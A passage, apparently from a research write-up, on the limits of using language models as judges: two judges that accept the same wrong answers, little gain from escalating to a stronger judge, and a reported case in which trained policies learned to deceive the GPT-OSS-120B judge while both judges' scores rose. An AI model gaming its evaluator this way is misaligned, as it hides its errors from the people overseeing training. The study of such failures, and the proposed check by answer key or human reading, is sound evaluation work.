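More calls to the stronger judge don't help when both judges accept the same bad answer. The gap between their scores doesn't widen, an audit adds no penalty, and routing the answer to the stronger judge returns the same verdict. On the 2,332 items where Jev was completely confident, it and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2. Both were marked wrong on about 50, though some of the labels were probably incorrect.

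*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a better second judge by sending uncertain cases to the vendors' more expensive models. Even with the best possible thresholds, this raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge.

Such errors can also spread during training. When Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B, the scores it gave rose along with the training judge's, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. Checking answers against an answer key or having a person read them can still catch such errors, and 20 answers at each of the 15 checkpoints is only 300 to read.
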